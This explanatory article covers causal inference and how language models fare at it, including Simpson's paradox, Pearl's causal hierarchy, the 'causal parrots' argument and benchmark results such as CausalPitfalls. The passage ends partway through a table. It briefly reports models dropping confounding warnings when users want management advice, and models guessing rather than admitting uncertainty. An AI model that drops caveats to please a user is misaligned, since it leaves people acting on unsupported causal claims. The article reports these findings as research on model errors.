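# Why language models argue well about causes but infer them poorly from data

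## What it takes to infer a cause from data

Causal inference is the part of statistics that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call "the science of understanding the consequences of interventions", such as prescribing a drug, raising a tax or closing a school. They add that it needs assumptions that an ordinary analysis of associations does not. Researchers in medicine, economics and public policy have long done this work themselves, but many now pass part of it to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can write and run code.

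Language models talk about causes very well. Asked what confounding is, a model will explain that two things can move together because something else drives both. Given a spreadsheet and asked whether a drug works, the same model may report a number that is confounded in just this way. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner? (2023)* concluded that ChatGPT was good at generating causal explanations and poor at causal reasoning, and newer models show a similar gap. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models (OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) six workplace correlations, each with a readily available alternative explanation. In one, a firm adopted AI and its staff wrote reports 40 percent faster, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time. When the prompt asked for an academic examination of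 the causal relationships, 92 to 100 percent of the answers named a specific problem such as confounding. When it asked for advice to bring to a management meeting, 7 to 18 percent did. After a one-line request to reconsider the causal relationships, the warnings returned in 73 to 100 percent of answers.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because all six scenarios concern companies adopting AI and one of the tested models did the grading. Still, the rate fell by more than 80 points in every model, which is too much for a lenient or strict grader to explain. The models could give the warning, but mostly did not when somebody wanted a recommendation. The omission is easiest to see in a dataset small enough to work through by hand.

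### One table, more than one right answer

Eight hundred patients have the same illness. Half of them took a drug, by their own or their doctor's choice, and half did not.

| | Recovered with drug | Recovered without drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 240 of 300 (80%) | 85 of 100 (85%) | −5 points |
| Old | 30 of 100 (30%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | −5 points |
| Everyone | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | +20 points |

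Overall, patients who used the drug did 20 points better than those who didn't, but within both the young and old groups, they did 5 points worse. All three figures are correct. Young patients recover more often whether or not they take the drug, and they make up three quarters of the drug group but only a quarter of the other group. This difference in age makes the drug look beneficial in the combined figures.

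Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl traces related observations to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. The reversal is named after Edward Simpson, whose 1951 paper on it does not contain the word "causal". That omission matters because which row to believe is a causal question.

A causal graph makes the question precise. It is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop, so it is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Here, arrows run from age to the drug, from age to recovery, and from the drug to recovery. Age is a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Two paths therefore connect the drug with recovery. The direct arrow represents the drug's effect. The other path, drug ← age → recovery, creates an association that would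 exist even if the drug had no effect. Pearl calls this a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment.

Holding age fixed blocks the detour. Pearl's back-door criterion gives the general rule: a set of variables suffices for adjustment if it contains nothing that the treatment affects and if it blocks every back-door path. Such a set is an *adjustment set*. With a valid set Z, the recovery rate that would follow from giving everyone treatment x is

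P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to x from outside, as opposed to merely observing that X has that value. In words: take the recovery rate within each age group, then average the groups by their size in the whole population. Half of the 800 patients are young, so

- with the drug: 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.55
- without it: 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.60

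The drug lowers recovery by 5 points. The pooled figure of 67.5 percent differs only because it weights the same two recovery rates, 0.80 and 0.30, by the age mix of the people who happened to take the drug: 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.675.

The same numbers could come from a trial in which the data should not be split. In this trial, a coin toss decided who got the drug, and the rows record blood pressure a week after treatment instead of age. "Low blood pressure" replaces "young", and "high blood pressure" replaces "old". The drug lowers blood pressure, so 300 of the 400 treated patients end up with low pressure, compared with 100 of the 400 untreated patients.

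Blood pressure is now a *mediator*, a step on the path from the drug to recovery. Only the coin influenced who took the drug, so there is no back-door path, and the pooled +20 points is the correct total effect. Splitting by blood pressure would leave out the drug's main benefit, which comes from lowering blood pressure. The −5 is the drug's direct effect, the part that does not run through blood pressure, provided that nothing unmeasured affects both blood pressure and recovery (the coin randomised the drug but not blood pressure). The drug raises the share of patients with low pressure by 50 points, and low pressure goes with a recovery rate 50 points higher, so the effect through blood pressure is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 points. Adding the direct effect of −5 gives the total of +20.

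A doctor with the age version of the table should withhold the drug. A doctor with the blood-pressure version should prescribe it.

Pearl shows that a rule based on timing, adjusting for whatever came before the treatment and nothing that came after, is not enough either. Suppose that patients again chose for themselves whether to take the drug, and that the data include whether each patient had a check-up in the previous year. Some clinics press their patients to have check-ups and also favour the drug. People who exercise go to more check-ups and also recover more often. Suppose also that the choice of clinic has no other effect on recovery, and that exercise does not affect who takes the drug. The check-up is then a *collider*, a common effect of two other variables, on the path drug ← clinic → check-up ← exercise → recovery.

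Colliders behave the opposite way from confounders. The path through a collider is blocked until you hold the collider fixed. In Pearl's example, two coins are tossed independently, but once you learn that at least one shows tails, a head on one guarantees a tail on the other. In the same way, among patients who had a check-up, those whose clinic did not push them are more likely to exercise, so adjusting for the check-up creates a spurious association. The right answer is the pooled +20, even though the check-up came before the treatment. The table could still be exactly the same.

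The numbers alone do not determine which analysis is right. In 1981, Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick gave an example in which the combined table was right in one setting and the separate tables in another, although the data were identical. By Pearl's account, they showed that no statistical criterion could identify the wrong choice. Choosing correctly requires knowledge from outside the table, such as the fact that drugs do not change people's ages.

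Sometimes nobody has that knowledge. Ghassami (2026), in *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity*, studies a real case: PFAS, a family of persistent industrial chemicals, and uric acid in the blood. Weak kidneys clear PFAS slowly and also raise uric acid, which makes kidney function a confounder. But PFAS exposure may itself weaken the kidneys, which would make kidney function a mediator. Ghassami proves that no single formula can compute from the data the total effect whenever the variable is a confounder and the natural direct effect (the usual definition of a direct effect) whenever it is a mediator, because the same data can arise from both situations with different answers. The exception is when the treatment effect is equal in every group, as in the drug table, which is why −5 was the total effect in the age version and the direct effect in the blood-pressure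 version.

*Simpson's Paradox (2021)* offers a non-causal account of the paradox, which it describes as a minority view, and points out that both tables can be meaningful for the same data if the questions differ. That is true and compatible with everything above. An insurer predicting how many current users of the drug will recover should use the pooled 67.5 percent, in the age version as well, because the insurer is not proposing to change what anyone takes.

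### Three levels of question

The insurer and the doctor are asking different kinds of question. A standard way to sort them starts from a *structural causal model* (SCM), which consists of a causal graph and an equation for how each variable gets its value from its direct causes and from chance. Replacing one variable's equation with a constant, while leaving the others unchanged, represents an intervention. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows how every such model yields answers at three levels.

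- **Association**, or seeing: how likely is recovery among people who took the drug?
- **Intervention**, or doing: how likely would recovery be if everyone got the drug?
- **Counterfactual**, or imagining: this patient went untreated and died. Would the drug have saved them?

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Some patients in a population have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and doctors usually prescribe a drug when they see that symptom. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Among patients who took the drug, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who did not. Yet 25 percent would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40 percent would survive if nobody were. At the counterfactual level, only about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug,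 while about 89 percent of the untreated survivors would have died if they had taken it. The doctors usually gave the drug to patients it helps, but a naive reader of their records would conclude that everyone should take it.

Bareinboim and colleagues can compute all of this because they wrote the equations. An analyst usually has only data, and even a perfect experiment leaves counterfactual questions open because no patient goes through both arms of the trial. The randomised version of the drug table shows that the drug raises recovery from 47.5 to 67.5 percent, but the share of patients who would recover *only* with the drug could still be anywhere from 20 to 52.5 percent. It is 20 percent if the drug prevents nobody's recovery, and 52.5 percent if the drug cures everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill but prevents many of the others from recovering.

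Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this, the *causal hierarchy theorem*. For almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. Between seeing and doing, this holds for every model, because some other model always produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to an intervention. Without causal assumptions, observational data therefore do not generally determine what an intervention would do. A larger sample does not remove this limit, because the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the observed probabilities.

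An example from the same work shows that a treatment can have an effect even when the data show no correlation. Suppose that treatment and recovery are unrelated in the data: half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated. This could mean that the treatment does nothing. The data would look the same, however, if half of all patients recover regardless, a quarter never recover, and a quarter recover only if treated but never take the treatment of their own accord. In that case, treating everyone would raise recovery from 50 to 75 percent.

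Adding a causal graph to the data makes many questions about interventions answerable, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a reason to despair. The −5 in the age version is one such answer. Causal assumptions are needed even without Pearl's notation. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule (2019)* works through Simpson's paradox with ordinary Bayesian inference and gets results equivalent to those from Pearl's calculus, and the preferred treatment still depends on the causal assumptions. A language model given only a table needs such assumptions as much as any statistician does. It can add background knowledge from its training text, but its conclusion then depends on whether that knowledge is right and whether the model uses it.

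Data can partly reveal the graph through *conditional independences*, which are pairs of variables that become unrelated once others are held fixed. If A causes B and B causes C, with no other arrows, then A and C are unrelated among cases with the same B. The same holds if B is a common cause of A and C. If B is their common effect, A and C are unrelated overall but become related once B is fixed. *Causal discovery*, the attempt to infer the graph from the data, relies on such differences, and the PC algorithm is its best-known method. This approach also has to assume there are no coincidences like the hidden quarter of patients above, where an effect exists but produces no correlation.

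However, many graphs can imply the same conditional independences. These graphs form a *Markov equivalence class*, and no independence test can tell them apart. The age graph and the blood-pressure graph belong to the same class, along with the four other graphs that connect every pair of the three variables, because none of the six implies any independence. Independence tests on the drug table would identify only this class, whose graphs imply different answers about whether the drug helps.

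### Identification and estimation

A causal analysis of real data has two parts that go wrong in different ways. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) calls them *identification* and *estimation*. Identification, the conceptual part, means deciding whether the quantity of interest, called the *estimand*, can be recovered from the available data under the assumptions, and by what design. Estimation, the numerical part, means computing the estimand from a finite sample and quantifying the uncertainty. In the age version, the estimand is the average treatment effect (ATE), which is the recovery rate if everyone took the drug minus the rate if nobody did.

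The drug table shows why identification and estimation need separate attention. With age as the only confounder, the back-door formula identifies the ATE, and the estimate is −5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −12 to +2. Eight hundred patients are too few to be sure that the drug does harm. Ten times as many patients with the same proportions would be enough, because the interval would shrink to about −7 to −3. An analyst who skipped identification and compared the pooled groups would get +20, with an interval of about 13 to 27. Ten times the data would shrink that interval to 18 to 22, but it would still be centered on the wrong number. More data makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct a mistake in identification, and the added precision makes the wrong answer look more convincing.

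Identification can also fail outright. If sicker patients tended to get the drug and nobody recorded how sick they were, no choice of weights would help. The analyst would need another source of comparison, such as an experiment, an instrument, a cutoff rule or a difference-in-differences design, or would have to *abstain*, which means answering that the data do not determine the effect. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes abstention in its test of data-science agents, which are models that run code over several steps. The agent must first decide whether the effect is identifiable, and if it is not, only abstaining receives credit.

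Tests that vary how much help a model gets suggest that identification, or working out what to adjust for, is the harder part. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simulated datasets for fifteen kinds of statistical trap, including a drug that looks helpful overall but harms both young and old. The easiest wording of the drug question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, so the model doesn't have to identify it. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Averaged over all fifteen traps, the best model, o4-mini, scored 61 percent of the available points on the easiest wording and 18 percent on the hardest. When it could write code, the drop was smaller, from 57 to 33 percent.

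Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do far better on related tests. In *CausalDS*, GPT-6 Astra passed 96 percent of the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, abstentions included, and GPT-5.5 passed 81 percent. The comparison is loose, though, because each *CausalDS* problem comes with a story that describes what causes what, while the model has to work that out itself in Du and colleagues' hardest wording.

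### What counts as a causal hallucination

Hallucination generally means that a language model produces fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence, as Alansari and Luqman (2025) define it in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, emphasize that models guess because training and evaluation reward a plausible answer over an admission of uncertainty. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) uses "causal hallucination" for the narrower error of mistaking correlation for causation, and classifies calculation errors separately.

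For data analysis, the most useful definition keeps that separation but is otherwise broader. A *causal hallucination* is a causal claim presented as following from the data when the data and the stated assumptions do not support it. In the age version of the table, a model that sets up the back-door formula correctly and then adds 0.40 and 0.15 to get 0.65 has made an arithmetic error, which anyone can find with a calculator. If a model instead reports that the drug raises recovery by 20 points, its arithmetic is correct, but the claim is a causal hallucination because the age graph does not support it.

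A model can also hallucinate an effect when it adjusts for other variables. In the blood-pressure version, a model that splits the table and reports −5 as the drug's total effect is hallucinating, though it may well sound more careful than one that doesn't split it. If the rows are labeled only "group A" and "group B" and nothing is known about how patients came to take the drug, any single figure for the effect is a hallucination. A sound response would be either to abstain or to state which figure goes with which assumption.

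A claim is hallucinated if it lacks support, even if it happens to be true. The drug in the unlabelled table may really help, but a model that says so based on the pooled row is still guessing, and the same guess can be wrong for another table whose identical numbers arose in a different way. Running the analysis in code removes most arithmetic errors but does not by itself prevent hallucinations, because code that compares two pooled recovery rates runs without an error message.

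## How models answer causal questions from what they have read

When asked whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude, a language model answers correctly without using any data on either. Its training text included encyclopedia articles and textbooks where the two words appear together, and it learned which statements tend to accompany them. It answers with the most likely statement. It may add a paragraph about air pressure, since the training text also contains many of those, but that paragraph may not reflect any analysis.

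### Names against numbers

Language models can often tell which of two variables is the cause from their names alone. A standard test is the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature. Statistical methods receive the measurements for each pair and must pick the cause. Independence tests can't show which of two variables is the cause when there are no others to compare, so these methods need extra assumptions, for instance about the shape of the random noise. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models only the variables' names. *CausalEval* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores. Three statistical methods got 68 to 75 percent of the pairs right and a fourth got 83 percent, while GPT-3.5 got 81 to 89 percent, depending on the prompt, and GPT-4 got 96 percent. The survey *Causal Inference with Large Language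 Model* (2024) describes a similar advantage for language models on a medical dataset about nerve pain.

A study of whole causal graphs found a similar result. In *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning*, Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga (2024) gave GPT-4 only variable labels and asked people to rate the graphs it drew. The raters judged them the most accurate, slightly ahead of graphs by domain experts and far ahead of graphs that algorithms had learned from data.

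But the two sides in these contests had different information. An algorithm given only two columns of numbers has no way to use the fact that one of them is altitude. The scores show that the names of well-studied variables carry a lot of causal information, often more than a few hundred measurements do. They don't show how well a model would infer the direction of a causal link that nobody has written about.

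Recall also becomes unreliable outside familiar examples. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, asked models to identify the confounders in the Coronary Drug Project, a heart-disease trial for which several published studies list confounders chosen by experts. The training data included text about those lists, but the models labelled the experts' confounders as confounders only slightly more often than they did other variables. Their answers also changed with the prompt and the order of the multiple-choice options. This is probably because few texts discuss this trial, while many discuss altitude. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration*, cite work by Tao Feng and colleagues in which models did better at causal discovery when their training text mentioned causal relations more often.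 Liu, Xu and colleagues also note that judging one pair of variables at a time can produce a loop, which no causal graph allows.

### The causal parrot argument

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of where models' answers to causal questions come from. It sets out to explain why language models often answer questions about interventions correctly, even though their training text is a very large set of observations, which by the causal hierarchy theorem should not be enough to answer them.

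Zečević and colleagues point out that the theorem applies only to observations without causal assumptions, while text is full of causal assumptions that people have written down. For example, someone could learn that altitude affects temperature by collecting readings from many cities and mountains and fitting a causal model to them, with suitable assumptions about the noise, or by reading about it on Wikipedia. Both sources reflect the same physics, but the Wikipedia reader doesn't need to make the inference because somebody else already has.

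Their second example shows how this could work formally. Across countries, chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates per head have a correlation of about 0.79, with Switzerland at the top. National wealth is a plausible common cause. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich, and only rich countries can eat a lot of chocolate or win a lot of prizes. For each rich country, one coin toss decides whether it eats a lot of chocolate and another decides whether it wins a lot of prizes. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but among the countries that eat a lot of chocolate the share is half. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall share at a quarter, although someone who mistook the correlation for an effect would expect it to rise to half.

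A second structural causal model can have a single variable whose value is the graph of the first, chocolate ← wealth → laureates. Anyone who merely *observes* this variable sees that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, and so knows that the answer is a quarter. Zečević and colleagues call the second model a *meta SCM*, a structural causal model whose observational data can be used to answer interventional questions about another. An article explaining that rich countries simply have more of both lets a reader answer the question in the same way. A language model that learns which answers follow which questions in such articles is learning correlations among causal facts.

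From this, Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. This is why they compare the models to parrots. Proving the conjecture would require identifying the meta SCM behind the training text, showing that the causal facts are the best answers by the training objective, and showing that models do in fact give them. They acknowledge that the first two are close to infeasible, so their experiments address only the third.

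The researchers tested GPT-3, Luminous (from the German company Aleph Alpha) and Meta's OPT, and later added GPT-4. One set had 20 questions, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, with chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3 got 9 right, Luminous 10, OPT 4 and GPT-4 all 20. An earlier version of the paper was online when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the questions may have been in its training data. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 also got all 20, while Luminous and OPT improved largely by giving the same answer to nearly every question, which was enough to score 75 percent.

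Another experiment required only recall. For six small datasets with accepted causal graphs, the researchers asked about every possible arrow in five wordings. They scored the resulting graphs against the accepted ones using F1, which combines the share of a model's arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that it found. A perfect score is 1. GPT-3 averaged between 0.11 and 0.47 and GPT-4 between 0.51 and 0.64, and GPT-3's graph could change noticeably with the wording. However, the scoring penalizes some correct answers. Three of the five wordings ask only whether two things are related, so a correct "yes" produces arrows in both directions, one of them wrong. Flawless answers about altitude and temperature would therefore average 0.80, which is what Luminous scored.

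### What the argument leaves open

These experiments show that the models of 2022 and 2023 recalled causal facts erratically, but they do not establish the conjecture that the correct answers were recitations. One of the paper's own results is hard to reconcile with that conjecture. Six questions used invented words, such as "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", in chains like those above. GPT-4 got all six right without worked examples, and GPT-3 got none. GPT-4 could not have read what a Quab causes, so it must have applied a rule to the premises in the prompt. It presumably learned the rule from text, but applying a rule to new premises takes more than recalling a stored fact.

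Knowing that a model took one answer from its reading does not show what else the model can do. A doctor who recites that smoking causes lung cancer may or may not be able to analyse a trial, and we can only find out by giving the doctor one to analyse.

Zečević and colleagues also dismiss high scores on the Tübingen pairs as meaningless, because the compilers do not guarantee every answer and some pairs are odd (one matches the week of measurement with the protein content of cows' milk). That goes too far, because a few doubtful pairs cannot produce 96 percent agreement. They argue more convincingly that a model can score this well by reproducing facts from its training text, even if it cannot infer them.

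Knowing the facts is still very useful. An analyst can read the drug table correctly whether they discovered that drugs do not change people's ages or read it somewhere. By the paper's own definition, a model is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional fact, wherever the fact came from. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) observes that most scientific studies mix familiar variables with new ones, so a model that has only memorised the literature could still fill in the familiar part of the graph. It may get the rest of the graph wrong, along with any familiar part where the usual fact is false in the case at hand. A model can also learn false causal claims from text as easily as true ones.

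### Order, time and stories

Much text describes one event following another without stating a cause outright. To test what models infer from such text, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, invented 100 events with names like "event12", so that no model could have read about them. They trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on sentences about the order of the events, then tested which causal relations it inferred.

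The model mostly learned which event was mentioned first in the sentence. After training on sentences of the form "X preceded Y", it chose "X causes Y" in 93 percent of cases where X did cause Y. When the test worded the same relation as "Y is caused by X", it chose correctly in only 2 percent of cases. After training on "Y followed X", which means the same thing as "X preceded Y", it scored 0 percent on the first wording and 100 percent on the second. Versions of Llama 2 up to ten times larger did no better.

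Mixing the two sentence orders during training weakened this habit, even when only a tenth of the sentences had the less common order. It also exposed the *post hoc* fallacy, as the models now treated X happening before Y as evidence that X caused Y. They made this error more often than the one time in three expected from guessing, and the error rate rose with model size. The smallest model did correctly infer from the timing, in 77 percent of cases, that the later event had not caused the earlier one. But when given sentences such as "if X had not happened, Y would not have happened", which do imply a cause, it was right 29 percent of the time, no better than chance.

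Further training can reduce the *post hoc* error. When Joshi and colleagues added explicit statements about which events did and did not cause each other, the model became more likely to infer no causal relation between other pairs it knew only by their timing. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the experiment used placeholder names such as "event12" rather than realistic text such as medical journal articles, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment still shows how a model can learn a causal claim that no sentence in its training text made.

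Similar errors appeared in models that only had to read a story and answer questions about it. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama 3.1 on short texts that stated every causal link. In one, a wine tasting made a charity fundraiser possible, and the wine tasting had itself resulted from an art exhibition. Human readers recovered the correct order in 98 of 100 sampled stories. GPT-4o did very well when a story told causes before effects. When a story told effects first, as the fundraiser story does, GPT-4o often mistook the event mentioned first for the cause, and longer stories made this worse.

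Models also had trouble with stories that contradicted common knowledge. Yamin and colleagues built some of their stories from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims gathered from the web, and separated the relations that GPT-4o classified as atypical from the rest. One atypical chain led from streambank erosion to higher prices. They asked GPT-4o the questions directly, then with an instruction to reason step by step, and finally by having it write out the story's whole causal graph and answer from it.

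| Accuracy of GPT-4o | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Read off extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written sentences, typical relation | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written sentences, atypical relation | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences, typical relation | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences, atypical relation | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The last column shows that GPT-4o could in fact extract the right structure from the story, including the implausible parts, but when asked about a single pair, it answered according to what is usually true. In the backwards stories, giving the model the extracted graph along with the story undid the gain. With models of that generation, it was therefore better to ask for the whole graph and then work out the answer from it without the model.

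### Familiar names in newer models

*CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) found traces of the same reliance on experience in models from late 2025, though these are far better at reading. The study took multiple-choice questions about causes and effects in news stories and turned each into four tasks: answer the question, decide whether the passage contains enough information to answer it, decide whether a proposed causal chain is correct, and grade an answer on a four-level scale from "correct and reliable" to "incorrect and unreliable". Each task came in four versions: the original, a paraphrase, one with an irrelevant detail added, and one with a made-up name in place of a real one ("artificial intelligence" became "synthetica cognita"). The study tested 18 models on the resulting 8,920 items.

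Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall, at 71 percent, just ahead of GPT-5.1. All 18 models scored higher with made-up names than their average on the other three versions. The difference was 13 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5 for GPT-5.1 and 2 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Li and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer from prior knowledge when the names are real, and that unfamiliar names make them rely on the passage.

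The breakdown by task makes this less clear-cut. Here "real names" is the average of the three versions that keep them.

| Accuracy | GPT-5.1, real names | GPT-5.1, made-up names | Claude Sonnet 4.5, real names | Claude Sonnet 4.5, made-up names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Is it answerable? | 86% | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Is the causal chain correct? | 56% | 54% | 48% | 93% |
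| Grade the answer | 35% | 60% | 42% | 52% |

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5, the entire advantage of made-up names comes from the grading task. Human annotators also agreed least on that task, with an agreement score of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect, against 0.72 to 0.93 on the other tasks. On everything else, both models did slightly worse with made-up names. Claude's improvement on causal chains, from guessing level to 93 percent, is much more striking, and it was the same in three repetitions. Li and colleagues suggest that Claude avoids drawing negative conclusions about familiar subjects, but they base this on an item about bad press for AI, and no other model showed anything similar.

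The low scores on causal chains are the more reliable finding. Most of the models scored close to 50 percent, which is what guessing would give, although they had little trouble with the original questions. Grok 4 was the exception, at 77 percent. A model can evidently choose the right effect and still accept a wrong explanation of how it came about, which matters to anyone who uses the explanation to check the answer.

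### Telling memory from reasoning

Li and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores on the original questions to memorization, because the news stories date from 2024 and were probably in the training data. They may be right, but the questions may simply be easy, since the prompt includes the passage and the scores hardly moved when the names were changed. High scores fit both explanations, so researchers have devised direct tests for memorization.

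The most telling tests require information that a model could not work out by reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues gave models such as GPT-4 the name of a well-known benchmark graph and asked them to list its variables. For Asia, a textbook graph about lung disease, the answers reached an F1 score of 0.75, although the variables cannot be deduced from the name. When the prompt also listed the variables, the models reproduced every arrow of Asia and of two other small graphs, Cancer and Earthquake. GPT-4 had balked at Earthquake when Zečević and colleagues asked about it one arrow at a time, because it had no information about the John and Mary who phone when the alarm goes off. That difficulty disappeared when the prompt named the benchmark. Recall was much weaker for larger graphs, with F1 scores of 0.36 to 0.49 for the arrows.

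Another approach is to use material that did not exist when the model was trained. Srivastava and colleagues collected four graphs from recent studies in which experts had worked out the causal relations. One covers Alzheimer's disease, two cover COVID-19 and one covers bus delays in Sweden. The same two recall tests scored zero on these graphs. A popular method that builds graphs from variable names reached 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph, compared with 0.93 on the similarly sized Asia graph.

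Memory and the difficulty of the Alzheimer's graph probably each explain part of that gap. The five experts disagreed substantially among themselves, and the final graph kept any arrow that at least two of them had drawn. If the models could not recite the graph, the correct answers behind the 0.54 came from general knowledge about age, brain volume and the like. Using such knowledge differs from both memorising the benchmark and inferring causes from data, and it may be the most useful thing a model can offer a scientist starting on a new graph.

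Renaming the variables is an easier test to run, but its results are harder to interpret. *DMCD* (2026), which introduces a method that starts from a graph drafted by a language model, replaced the variable descriptions in a chemical-plant dataset with the neutral labels used in the published graph, X₁ to Xₙ. A model that had memorised the graph could have reproduced it from those labels, but the researchers concluded that theirs had been relying on the meaning of the descriptions. However, renaming prevents a model from using legitimate knowledge as well as memorised answers, and a human expert would also struggle without the descriptions. A drop in accuracy after renaming therefore shows that a model was using the names, but not whether it had seen the correct graph before.

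*Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) used a recall test to exclude Sachs, a widely used benchmark, as too likely to have been in the training data. It also noted that a model that cannot list a dataset's variables may still have encountered its causal relations elsewhere. The model could have read a review article that describes them, for example. That is not a problem for someone who only needs to know the causal relations, provided the review was right.

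## When variable names outweigh the data

A model's recalled knowledge helps when it fits the data but can mislead when the two conflict, as in a dataset where a healthy-sounding drink makes people ill. To see which one the model follows, researchers change only the variable names and keep the numbers fixed.

### One drink, two labels

Du and colleagues simulated two datasets of 200 people each, recording each person's health, health awareness, lifestyle and consumption of a drink. The drink improved health in one dataset and harmed it in the other. Awareness and lifestyle affected both consumption and health, so a correct analysis had to adjust for them. The researchers gave three models each dataset twice, once with the drink labelled "HealthPlus" and once with "UltraSugar", and asked them to judge from the data whether it was beneficial or harmful.

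| Label | True effect | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini followed the label every time. Claude did not, but its verdict did not depend on the data either. It may never have used the numbers, or it may have compared people who drank more with people who drank less without adjusting. All three models were right in two cases out of four, the same as random guessing would average. Each model gave only one verdict per cell, so the test shows that the error happens but not how often.

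Du and colleagues also gave models real data on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the data showed a bias in favour of male applicants. Every model they tested answered wrongly. Some attributed the raw differences in success rates to gender, and others cited Simpson's paradox.

The data support neither answer. Simpson's paradox would require women to apply disproportionately to the most competitive disciplines, and they did not. Following a textbook analysis by Rafael Irizarry, Du and colleagues divided the difference between men's and women's odds of success in each discipline by its standard error. Men did better in some disciplines and women in others, and the results varied about as much as they would by chance alone. The difference in medical sciences looked significant by itself, but one such result is unsurprising across many tests.

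Finding no evidence of bias doesn't show that there was none. It is also unclear whether the models were misreading noise, as Du and colleagues suggest. The data come from "Gender contributes to personal research funding success in the Netherlands", a 2015 paper by Romy van der Lee and Naomi Ellemers. A model that named gender as the cause gave the paper's conclusion, which may well have been in its training data.

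### Fifteen traps with fewer and fewer hints

These two cases introduce *CausalPitfalls*, the benchmark of fifteen statistical traps mentioned earlier, which Du and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The traps fall into six categories, and each trap has five simulated datasets, making 75 in all. Each question has five wordings, from easiest to hardest, with fewer hints at each step. Ten models answered in two ways. In direct prompting, the model read the raw data and had to answer without code. In code-assisted prompting, it saw the first ten rows, wrote a Python script and then interpreted the script's output.

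GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric for each trap. Three doctoral students in statistics graded 150 of the same answers, and their average score differed from GPT-4o's by 11 percent of the available points. This difference is large for a single answer, since most models average below 40 percent, but errors in both directions partly cancel out over many answers.

The best model, o4-mini, averaged 40.7 percent with direct prompting and 43.0 percent with code. Scores fell as the questions included fewer hints. The table shows two models' scores, averaged over all 15 traps, next to the wording of the Simpson's paradox question.

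| Level | What the question contains | o4-mini, direct | o4-mini, code | GPT-4.1, direct | GPT-4.1, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | Names the confounder, says how to adjust for it, asks for confidence intervals | 60.7 | 56.7 | 38.0 | 57.8 |
| Easy | Names the confounder, asks for effects with uncertainty | 54.1 | 49.7 | 33.9 | 46.5 |
| Medium | Mentions "relevant confounders", asks for adjusted effects with uncertainty | 48.1 | 49.4 | 33.6 | 46.5 |
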